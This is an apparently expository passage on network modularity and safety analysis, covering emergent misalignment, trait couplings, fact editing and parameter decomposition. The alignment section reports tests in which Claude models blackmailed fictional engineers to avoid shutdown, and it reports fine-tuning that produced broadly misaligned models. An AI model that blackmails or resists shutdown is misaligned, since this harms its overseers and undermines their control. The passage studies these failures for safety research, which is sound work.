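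A better test would change the overlap between features while keeping the training data the same. If side effects shrank as the features' directions became closer to orthogonal, interference would be the likely cause. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies this test to steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. An equivalent experiment with harmful fine-tuning would directly test whether interference causes emergent misalignment.

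Some of Nadaf's other measurements are compatible with interference or another unspecific effect. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on a mixture of bad data from four subjects and on a harmless mixture of the same size, then measured how much more probable certain misaligned answers had become. The harmless mixture produced about 90% as much change as the bad one. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad mixture and only 1.0% after the harmless one. Any fine-tuning seems to shift many probabilities a little, perhaps partly through overlapping features, while most of the visible misbehaviour depends on the bad content of the data.

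The insecure-code data gave a similar result at the start of training. Nadaf calculated the direction of the first training step and how strongly it favoured misaligned answers. The step from insecure code favoured them only about 7% more than the step from the teaching version, and the step from ordinary friendly conversation favoured them more than either. A developer could not use the first step alone to tell safe training data from dangerous data.

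On present evidence, a shared mechanism explains the coherent part of emergent misalignment better than interference does. Pre-existing persona features can produce the behaviour, and removing them reduces or prevents it. Most of this evidence comes from small models in a single family. An engineer might reduce interference by widening the network, but if two behaviours depend on the same variable, the connection would remain even without superposition.

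### Alignment training that spreads too little

Developers also have the opposite problem, when a model trained to behave well in one situation still behaves badly in others. Anthropic, which develops Claude, met this problem after its models, in tests, blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop such behaviour, which the company calls agentic misalignment.

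Kutasov and colleagues began by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In each, the model had a strong goal and declined an unethical way to achieve it. The average misalignment rate on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. They point out that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

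Another training set looked less relevant but worked better. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, while the model itself had no goal, no tools and nothing to lose. This set improved test results by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When they skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

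In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have attached partly to the Claude character, and to have had less effect when the model was writing as another character. This resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, though the researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

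More recent experience at Anthropic has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

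Training on 6,000 examples of bad code can change a model's whole character, while 10,000 examples of good conduct barely change its behaviour in similar situations. The persona explanation suggests a possible reason. Quietly inserting security flaws is very unusual behaviour for an assistant, so the examples give a lot of information about what kind of author would write them. Claude Sonnet 4 already declined to commit blackmail in most of the tests, so examples of an assistant declining give little new information about its character. Explanations of why blackmail is wrong give more. Nobody has tested this comparison directly, and the two experiments used different models and different kinds of data.

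The narrow and the broad results create the same difficulty for safety analysis. An engineer who moves a fuel pipe can say which hazards the move will affect and which it won't, but a developer who fine-tunes a model can't yet predict either with much confidence. Developers fine-tune models routinely, so fine-tuning is one of the expected changes after which a division into parts has to remain valid.

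### What "unrelated" means inside a network

Descriptions of emergent misalignment usually say that the bad behaviour appears on questions "unrelated" to the training data. Two aircraft systems can be functionally unrelated but physically close, and engineers can measure the distance between them. Similarly, insecure code and praise for dictators are unrelated in subject but close in another sense, since a malicious author might write both. The control experiment with the security course weakened that connection and left the subject unchanged.

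Training text can create such connections between almost any two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about invented characters, each with two arbitrary traits. One character, Ducky, explained science as a playful rubber duck and also discouraged people from having human friends. The researchers trained models on 1,000 such documents mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them on examples of the first trait only.

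Models trained only on the documents never showed the second trait. Models that were then fine-tuned on the first trait showed the second in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. For example, a model trained on the documents and then fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began to urge users to let their friendships fade. The same fine-tuning did not cause this change in models that were not trained on the documents. The connection was also fairly specific, since fine-tuning on a similar trait that was not in the documents, such as a love of cats instead of owls, produced the second trait in at most 10% of answers.

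These connections can form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions designed to elicit this. No document mentioned both whisky and rubber ducks, so an analyst could not have found the connection by searching the training data for documents that mentioned both.

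Cross-zonal hazards in an aircraft can form similar chains, but inspectors can look for the route before anything leaks. Behavioural tests of the model before the second round of fine-tuning would have shown nothing wrong. Hahm and colleagues could sometimes reveal a connection without further training by instructing the model to act out the first trait. They could also prevent the second trait from appearing by training the model to unlearn it. Both methods require the analyst to already suspect at least one of the two behaviours.

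Connections can also depend on where the training data came from. Developers often fine-tune one model on answers written by another, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the current date and a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, they found that replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. They could not identify which features of the remaining examples carried the traits. A filter that checks each example for visible bad behaviour would therefore miss some of the data that causes that behaviour.

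Zhang and colleagues tried to measure nearness inside the network. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activations that training prompts and test prompts produced, and calculated the extent to which the two sets lay in the same subspace. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful answers and compared how the two sets of activations had shifted. The closer the test prompts had been to the training prompts, the more similar the shifts were. At a layer halfway through the model, this nearness accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for nearness to random directions. At the last layer, nearness to the training prompts accounted for only 26%.

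This is the closest equivalent so far to a floor plan, because a developer could calculate it before training. It predicts behaviour much less accurately than it predicts shifts in activations. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to explain between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how well aligned a model's answers were afterwards. Different training sets also led the same model to give misaligned answers to different questions, so a developer would need a new floor plan for each training set.

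## What it means for a trained network to be modular, and how it is tested

If each function of a network occupied its own part, a developer could change one function without disturbing the rest. Researchers call such a network modular, but they use the word in three senses. A network can be modular in one sense and not in the others.

A network is structurally modular if its weights make it near-decomposable in Simon's sense, with neurons as the components. It is functionally modular if removing one part harms one function and leaves others largely intact. It is architecturally modular if its developer designed it with separate parts. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The design fixes where the experts are, but training determines what each one does, so an expert need not match any function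 an engineer would recognise.

A module is a part with its own function. It is discovered if researchers find it after ordinary training, and imposed if developers designed the architecture or the training to produce it.

### Clusters of strong connections

A common measure of structural modularity is called Q. It applies to any graph, meaning a set of nodes with connections between them:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

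Here A_ij is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j, k_i is the total strength of node i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections. The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and δ is 1 if the two nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is therefore the share of connection strength that lies inside the groups, minus the share expected there by chance.

The four metal units described earlier form a graph with two connections of strength 1 and two of strength 0.01, so the total connection strength, m, is 2.02. If units 1 and 2 form one group and units 3 and 4 the other, 99% of the connection strength lies inside the groups. The share expected by chance is 50%, so Q is 0.49.

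In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues used a related measure to look for clusters in image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then divided the network into 12 groups and added up the share of each group's connection strength that led outside the group. The total can range from 0, for completely separate groups, to 12. Simple fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and most scored lower afterwards.

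A few large weights can make any network look clustered, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the shuffled versions with the original network. Networks they had trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 shuffled versions. Several large image classifiers trained by other researchers were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. The extra clustering came from how training had arranged the weights, but the clusters were still far from separate. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

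Because the method uses only the weights, it can't show what a cluster does. Neurons can also share a function without forming a cluster. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, looked in the last MLP of two language models for neurons with an unusually large influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Liu connected neurons whose activations rose and fell together and calculated a version of Q that allows for negative connections. The influential neurons scored 0.03 to 0.05 in the smaller model, where random groups scored 0.04, and 0.07 to 0.11 in the larger one, where random groups scored 0.09. These neurons were specialised, at least in their influence, but were no more clustered than random groups.

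Q is also an overall score, but safety can depend on a single connection. Q can be at most 0.5 for two groups, so the metal units are almost perfectly modular by this measure, even though their weak links could make the second pair unsafe.

### Removing a part to find its function

Researchers test functional modularity with a method borrowed from the study of brain damage. Suppose that ablating part A of a network harms function A but not function B. Part A might be specialised for function A, or function B might tolerate damage better. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by also showing that ablating part B harms function B but not function A. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

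Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied this reasoning to networks that had to find the odd one out among four images. In one task, three of the images showed one shape inside and touching another. The network therefore had to check whether one shape was inside the other and whether they touched. For each check, the researchers searched for a small set of weights that could perform it on its own but couldn't perform the other. They then removed that set from the full network and measured the damage to both checks.

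Removing the weights for one check often impaired that check more than the other, but the results varied between tasks. In some networks that had to count shapes and detect contact, detecting contact depended on a small, separable set of weights, while counting was spread more widely. Three sets of results did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights, in which any apparent module would be an accident of the search.

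Lepori and colleagues also point out that their method works only if researchers specify the functions in advance. Work on splitting classifiers avoids this difficulty because a classifier's classes already define its functions. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a research group's account of its own work, describes how the group split trained classifiers into one module per class in 2020. The group could reuse or replace these modules without retraining, and the results matched the original accuracy. It later extended the method to convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. A model that writes open-ended text has no predefined classes, so an engineer would first have to decide what each module should do.

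### How a rotation hides two separate functions

Like the rotated features for French and program code, whole functions can stay separate even if no neuron is specialised. Consider a layer with two neurons that passes on two numbers, a for task A and b for task B. In the simplest network, neuron 1 carries a and neuron 2 carries b. A rotated network mixes them:

n₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b

n₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

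The next layer undoes the mixing:

a = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂

b = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂

Both networks give the same outputs. If a is 2 and b is 1, the neurons in the rotated network have activations of 1 and 2. Ablating neuron 1 changes a from 2 to 1.2 and b from 1 to 1.6. Ablating neuron 2 changes a to 0.8 and b to −0.6. Either ablation harms both tasks, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that the tasks were inseparable.

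The result is different if the researcher ablates directions. Removing the component of the activations along (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.6, 0.8), from which the next layer calculates a = 0 and b = 1. Removing the component along (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, 1.2), from which it calculates a = 2 and b = 0. Each ablation sets one number to zero and leaves the other unchanged, which is a perfect double dissociation.

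Q does not detect this separation. If the inputs, neurons and outputs are the nodes of a graph, the simplest network consists of two unconnected chains and has a Q of 0.5. In the rotated network, every input connects to every neuron and every neuron connects to every output, so the same grouping gives a Q of only 0.07.

The rotation works because the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that a adds to the activations along (1, 0) and b adds along (0.6, 0.8). The values a = 2 and b = 1 now produce activations of 2.6 and 0.8, and the next layer recovers the numbers with

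a = n₁ − 0.75n₂

b = 1.25n₂

Ablating the first neuron changes a to −0.6 and leaves b at 1, as the researcher would want. But ablating the second neuron changes b to 0 and a to 2.6, so it harms both tasks. No rotation fully solves this problem, but the researcher can solve it with a linear map that converts the activations into a and b, sets one of them to zero, and converts the result back.

Such a map has to stretch some directions more than others. Its condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, which is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the map in this example. If the overlap between the two directions were 0.98 instead of 0.6, the condition number would be about 10, and small errors in the activations could become much larger errors in a and b. In a layer with superposition, no invertible map can give every feature its own axis, although groups of features may still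 be separable.

### Unit-level, orthogonal and linear modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turned these differences into a series of tests in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that researchers often confuse the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. The rotated network is an example where the first claim is true and the second is false.

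Their method applies a matrix T to a layer's activations h and divides the result into three blocks:

Th = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The blocks z_A and z_B should contain what tasks A and B need, and z_rest contains everything else. The three levels of modularity differ in which matrices the researchers allow:

- For unit-level modularity, T may only reorder the neurons, so each task must have neurons of its own.
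- For orthogonal modularity, T may also rotate the activations, so each task needs its own subspace, and the subspaces must be perpendicular.
- For linear modularity, T may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit, so the subspaces may be at other angles.

Each class of matrices contains the one before it. A network that is modular at the level of neurons is therefore modular at all three levels, while the rotated network is modular only at the last two.

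To find T, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two simple readouts, one that had to perform task A from z_A alone and one that had to perform task B from z_B alone. They then tested the result by ablation. At every step of the network's computation they applied T, set one block to zero, converted the activations back and let the network continue. They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index:

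DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0)

Here s_A is the accuracy task A loses from ablating its own block, and c_A is the accuracy it loses from ablating the other task's block. s_B and c_B are the same quantities for task B. If the intended losses, s_A and s_B, are 0.60 and 0.50, and the unintended losses, c_A and c_B, are 0.10 and 0.05, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The index subtracts the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one, so a single strong dissociation can't produce a high score.

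In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained each 256-neuron recurrent network on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Neurons counted as specialised if their activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks and 30% in the tanh networks.

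| Type of network | Ablating neurons | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, choosing neurons by their specialisation gave an index of 0.00, and searching for a better set raised it only to 0.08. Searches over rotations and linear maps found a clear double dissociation in the same networks. The softplus networks were modular at every level. They scored slightly lower with linear maps than with rotations, which must be due to the search or the test sample, because every rotation is also a linear map.

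A flexible enough method might find modules in anything, so this study's failures to find them are as informative as its successes. Saha and colleagues also tried pairs of tasks that share computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. For these pairs, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

A further check used networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Linear maps therefore don't automatically create a double dissociation.

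The motion and colour networks also show why researchers need ablation. An older method found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network represented motion along that direction but could do the task without it. Saha and colleagues used a linear map to find a subspace with more dimensions. Only ablating this subspace disrupted the motion task, and it largely spared the colour task.

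### The weaker evidence from vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also studied larger networks that other researchers had trained. They tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style in vision models, and syntax from meaning in language models. They judged these subspaces mostly by retrieval. They found the images nearest to a given image in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style, then did the same in the content subspace. If the subspaces are selective, the first count should be much higher than the second.

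In one vision model, the style subspace yielded 1.1 times as many style matches as the content subspace when T could only reorder neurons, 7.2 times as many when T was a rotation, and 16.1 times as many when T was a linear map. The effect disappeared when the content and style labels were random. The language models showed a similar progression for syntax and meaning, which were least separated when T could only reorder neurons.

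Retrieval shows that a subspace contains one kind of information more clearly than another, but not that the model uses the subspace. The motion direction in the recurrent networks shows why we can't assume that it does. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate under ablation, but in the paper they describe ablating these subspaces and testing the models' behaviour as a next step. The causal evidence for linear modularity therefore comes from recurrent networks with 256 neurons.

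Two further details limit how an engineer could use such a result. Some maps for the vision model had condition numbers of around 10,000, although the separation did not depend on such extreme values. The method also separates only two chosen functions at a time, and the remaining block can contain information that both use.

### What makes modules appear

The rotated network also helps explain when training produces modules that line up with neurons. Developers often add a penalty on weight size to the loss. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. The simplest version of the two-neuron network has four weights of 1, so both penalties are 4. The rotated version has four weights of size 0.8 and four of size 0.6, so its L2 penalty is still 4 but its L1 penalty is 5.6. An L1 penalty therefore favours the version with specialised neurons,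 while an L2 penalty favours neither.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same inputs. They silenced one weight at a time and recorded the effect on each calculation. They then kept the weights in each layer that mattered most for one calculation and silenced the rest. Networks trained with an L1 penalty still performed that calculation well but did worse on the other four.

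They also measured how strongly the influence of these weights was concentrated on single calculations. In the deepest of three layers, the score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty produced much weaker specialisation. The first layer stayed mostly shared at every setting, so even these networks were only partly modular. Specialisation may also have been easier in the later layers because the network gave each of its five answers through separate output neurons. Shi, Ouyang and Qian obtained similar results with a very small transformer but did not test large language models.

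Noise can have the same effect if it depends on activity. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, took the idea from biological neurons, whose activity tends to vary more when it is higher. They trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output depended on only one input, so a modular network would contain four separate channels. Networks trained without noise, or with noise of a constant size, mixed the inputs and later separated them. When the noise grew with a neuron's activation, the networks formed four channels.

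For a network with one hidden layer, they calculated how much error the noise adds on average:

ΔL = σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α

Here h_j is the activation of hidden neuron j, W_ij is its weight to output i, σ is the strength of the noise, and α determines how fast the noise grows with activation. If α is 0, the formula no longer depends on the activations and becomes an L2 penalty, which rotation doesn't change. If α is above 0, neurons that are highly active and have large outgoing weights add the most error. Adding a penalty of this form directly to the loss, without any noise, also produced modules.

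The method worked only in networks with nonlinear functions, and it worked better with ReLU than with tanh. The weaker result with tanh agrees with Saha's finding that tanh networks lack specialised neurons. Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, and the number of training examples needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Qian and colleagues found that networks that started out modular were more robust to noise and to inputs outside the range of their training data, so it may be easier to build modularity in than to wait for it to appear.

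### Finding a fact and editing it

Many researchers assumed that finding where a language model stored a fact would show where to edit it, just as finding a faulty valve shows an engineer which part to replace. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

The researchers located facts by causal tracing. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. They then ran the noisy version again, restoring the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring certain layers raised the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers carried the information.

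Next they used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one edit to one MLP, to replace each fact with a false one at several different layers. If location mattered, the edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where developers normally apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there.

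Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation even when they used other editing methods, or erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is plausible because an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream.

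Later work raised doubts about both halves of the assumption. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that a successful edit is also poor evidence of location. Wang and Veitch studied 16 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, out of 1,024 in a seven-billion-parameter model. With a simple editing method, changing these heads made the model more truthful, while changing random heads mostly did not. When they searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often worked just as well. They then tested 24 single heads and found five where an edit worked about as well as training across all the heads.

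An ablation can show that a network depends on a part, whereas a successful edit shows only that the part can influence the output, which is true of many parts connected to the residual stream.

Other researchers have found that location matters more for removing knowledge than for overriding it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train to make a model forget facts. Training the components that look up a fact, rather than those that most affect the output, made the forgetting harder to reverse and caused fewer side effects. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that targeting particular MLP layers helped models that process images and text to selectively forget specific people.

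The results of these studies can't be checked against the true location of a fact, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models in which they chose the location themselves. They trained two language models on the details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into groups and let training on each group change only its own set of weights, a random 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. They then applied existing methods for making a model forget and checked which weights the methods changed.

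Each method's score was the probability that a weight holding the unwanted information showed stronger signs of editing than a weight without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it made the model stop giving most of the addresses. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would return. The model treated with the method that had access to the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses, while those treated with the two methods that had to locate the information leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method was as resistant to leaks as the method with access to the correct weights.

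Knowing the true location can make a repair last longer, but current methods don't reliably find it. The experiment also made the information easier to isolate than it may be in an ordinary model, where training can spread a fact across any of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to confine memorised sensitive data to chosen weights or modules during training.

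## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

In the LACUNA experiment, researchers knew which weights held each email address because they had chosen those weights before training. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide an ordinary network's weights by function after training, without anyone naming the functions in advance. Researchers look for a way to split the weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original, so that each input needs only a few of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to all the weights of a small language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

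### Weight matrices as sums of rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

When a vector h enters the matrix, subcomponent c computes the dot product v_c · h and multiplies u_c by the result. So v_c determines what the subcomponent reads from the activations, and u_c determines what it writes. Δ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so that the sum equals the original matrix exactly. Training keeps Δ small.

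Every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many splits of this kind, so the researchers need further criteria to choose among them. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged splits equally well along the two axes or along any other pair of perpendicular directions. The researchers also allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the method can separate functions in superposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions. The method splits the network's first matrix into five subcomponents, one for each feature.

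Earlier versions of the method could not handle a whole language model. In the first (Braun et al., 2025), each component contained as many numbers as the entire network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the rank-one pieces, each of which takes only 1,536 numbers for a 768 by 768 matrix. They tested them on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

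*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on its answer for the other. But processing two sentences uses only a small part of the model, so this result doesn't show how the same edits would affect its output on other text.

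### Causal importance and simplicity

At each token position, the method gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that researchers can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means that they can't. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so a second network is trained to predict it from the activations in all the model's layers. The dimensions in the paper imply that this second network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it analyses. The division into parts therefore depends on a network whose workings are unexplained.

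To test the predictions, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can take any value from g to 1. The subcomponent always stays if g is 1, and can be removed completely (a mask of 0) only if g is 0. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances together so that the masked model gives nearly the same output as the original.

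Keeping every subcomponent would trivially pass this test. To prevent this, the minimality requirement adds a penalty for every importance above zero. Faithfulness to the weights means that the pieces add up to the original matrices, which Δ guarantees.

The simplicity requirement is harder to express in a formula. Rank-one pieces are simple, but one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when v_c · h was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty for each piece of roughly n log₂(1 + n), which grows slightly faster than n, the number of times the model needs the piece. A piece needed 500 times adds about 4,480 to the penalty, while two pieces needed 250 times each add about 3,990 together, so training favours splitting the first piece into two. The researchers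 are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### Why removing all unused pieces together is too weak a test

The importances can be wrong even if removing all the supposedly unused subcomponents at once leaves the output unchanged, because two of those subcomponents may cancel each other. Suppose subcomponent A raises the score of the word "Paris" by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unused. If an engineer later removed A alone, the score would drop by 3, and the odds of "Paris" against any other word would fall by a factor of about 20.

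Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, under which removing any combination of unused subcomponents, in full or in part, must not change the output. Removing A alone then shows that both pieces matter for this input.

The weaker test would also accept a decomposition that has nothing to do with the model. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a component that produces the right output for that text, and label all the other components unused. Removing all the unused components together would still give the right output, although the decomposition would only be a lookup table. The strict test rejects it because switching some of the unused components back on would spoil the output.

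The strict test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If a model needs one set of subcomponents for one text and another set for a second text, a version that keeps both sets should still handle both texts. This property resembles what the car industry calls freedom from interference, but it applies to pieces of a matrix.

It is impossible to try every combination, because a typical position has about 9,770 unused subcomponents and there are around 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways to remove some of them, even before counting partial removals. The researchers instead train on random combinations and also run a search that repeatedly adjusts the masks to make the output worse. This search is the main addition to the 2025 method. Without it, Bushnaq and colleagues got decompositions that coped with random removals but did worse than random guessing in the worst cases.

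### Results for a 67-million-parameter model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that the researchers decomposed. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were alive after training, meaning that the model still needed them for some inputs. The model needs an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token position.

The number of live subcomponents hardly changed when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many subcomponents in total. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, where researchers largely choose the number of latents. The subcomponents are less stable than their number. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when researchers repeated the full decomposition from a different random start, the closest matches between the two runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1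 means the same direction. Some of this difference is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces can be split in many equivalent ways.

Many subcomponents have recognisable roles, and those in the attention matrices usually extend across several heads. For example, the decomposition found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that produced attention to the previous token in several heads, although one head had appeared to specialise in this behaviour. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. An analyst who treated each head as a part would have divided this mechanism and attributed most of it to a single head.

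Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of the model's ability the decomposition captures by comparing the decomposed model's loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in training. A decomposed model that recovers 8% of the training compute predicts text only as well as the original did after 8% of its training.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
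| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random amounts of the unused subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

This measure is severe because models improve slowly late in training. Leaving out Δ raises the loss by only 0.01, but that is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of 10% for the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced only a single layer, though the models are too different for a close comparison. Still, an analyst who explained the small model through its 205 important subcomponents per position would be explaining a noticeably worse model.

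The worst-case results are weaker. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original network's using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for harmful removals to 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about 44%, and a divergence of 25.3 would mean a probability of about 1 in 90 billion. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The search can therefore make the model much worse than random guessing by removing only material that the decomposition classified as unused.

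### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents behind individual predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model correctly predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To do this, it has to carry information about the opening bracket forward to the last token. The researchers recalculated the importances for this one prediction, first with the weak test and then with the strict one.

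Under the weak test, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket, but the prediction failed completely when the researchers searched for harmful combinations among the subcomponents they had left out. Under the strict test, 158 subcomponents remained, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks.

Two of these subcomponents, in the MLPs of the last two layers, contribute most directly to the answer. Removing one from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other marks, such as ")", so these two subcomponents seem mainly to select the type of bracket.

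Information about the opening bracket reaches them through attention. When the researchers removed the subcomponents that write the second attention layer's output at the last token, the probability in the original model fell to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the set of 158, with all the unused subcomponents also absent, the probability stayed near 1. An engineer who relied on this weak test would have concluded that the attention layer did not matter. With the unused subcomponents instead set to their most harmful combination, the probability fell to 0.021.

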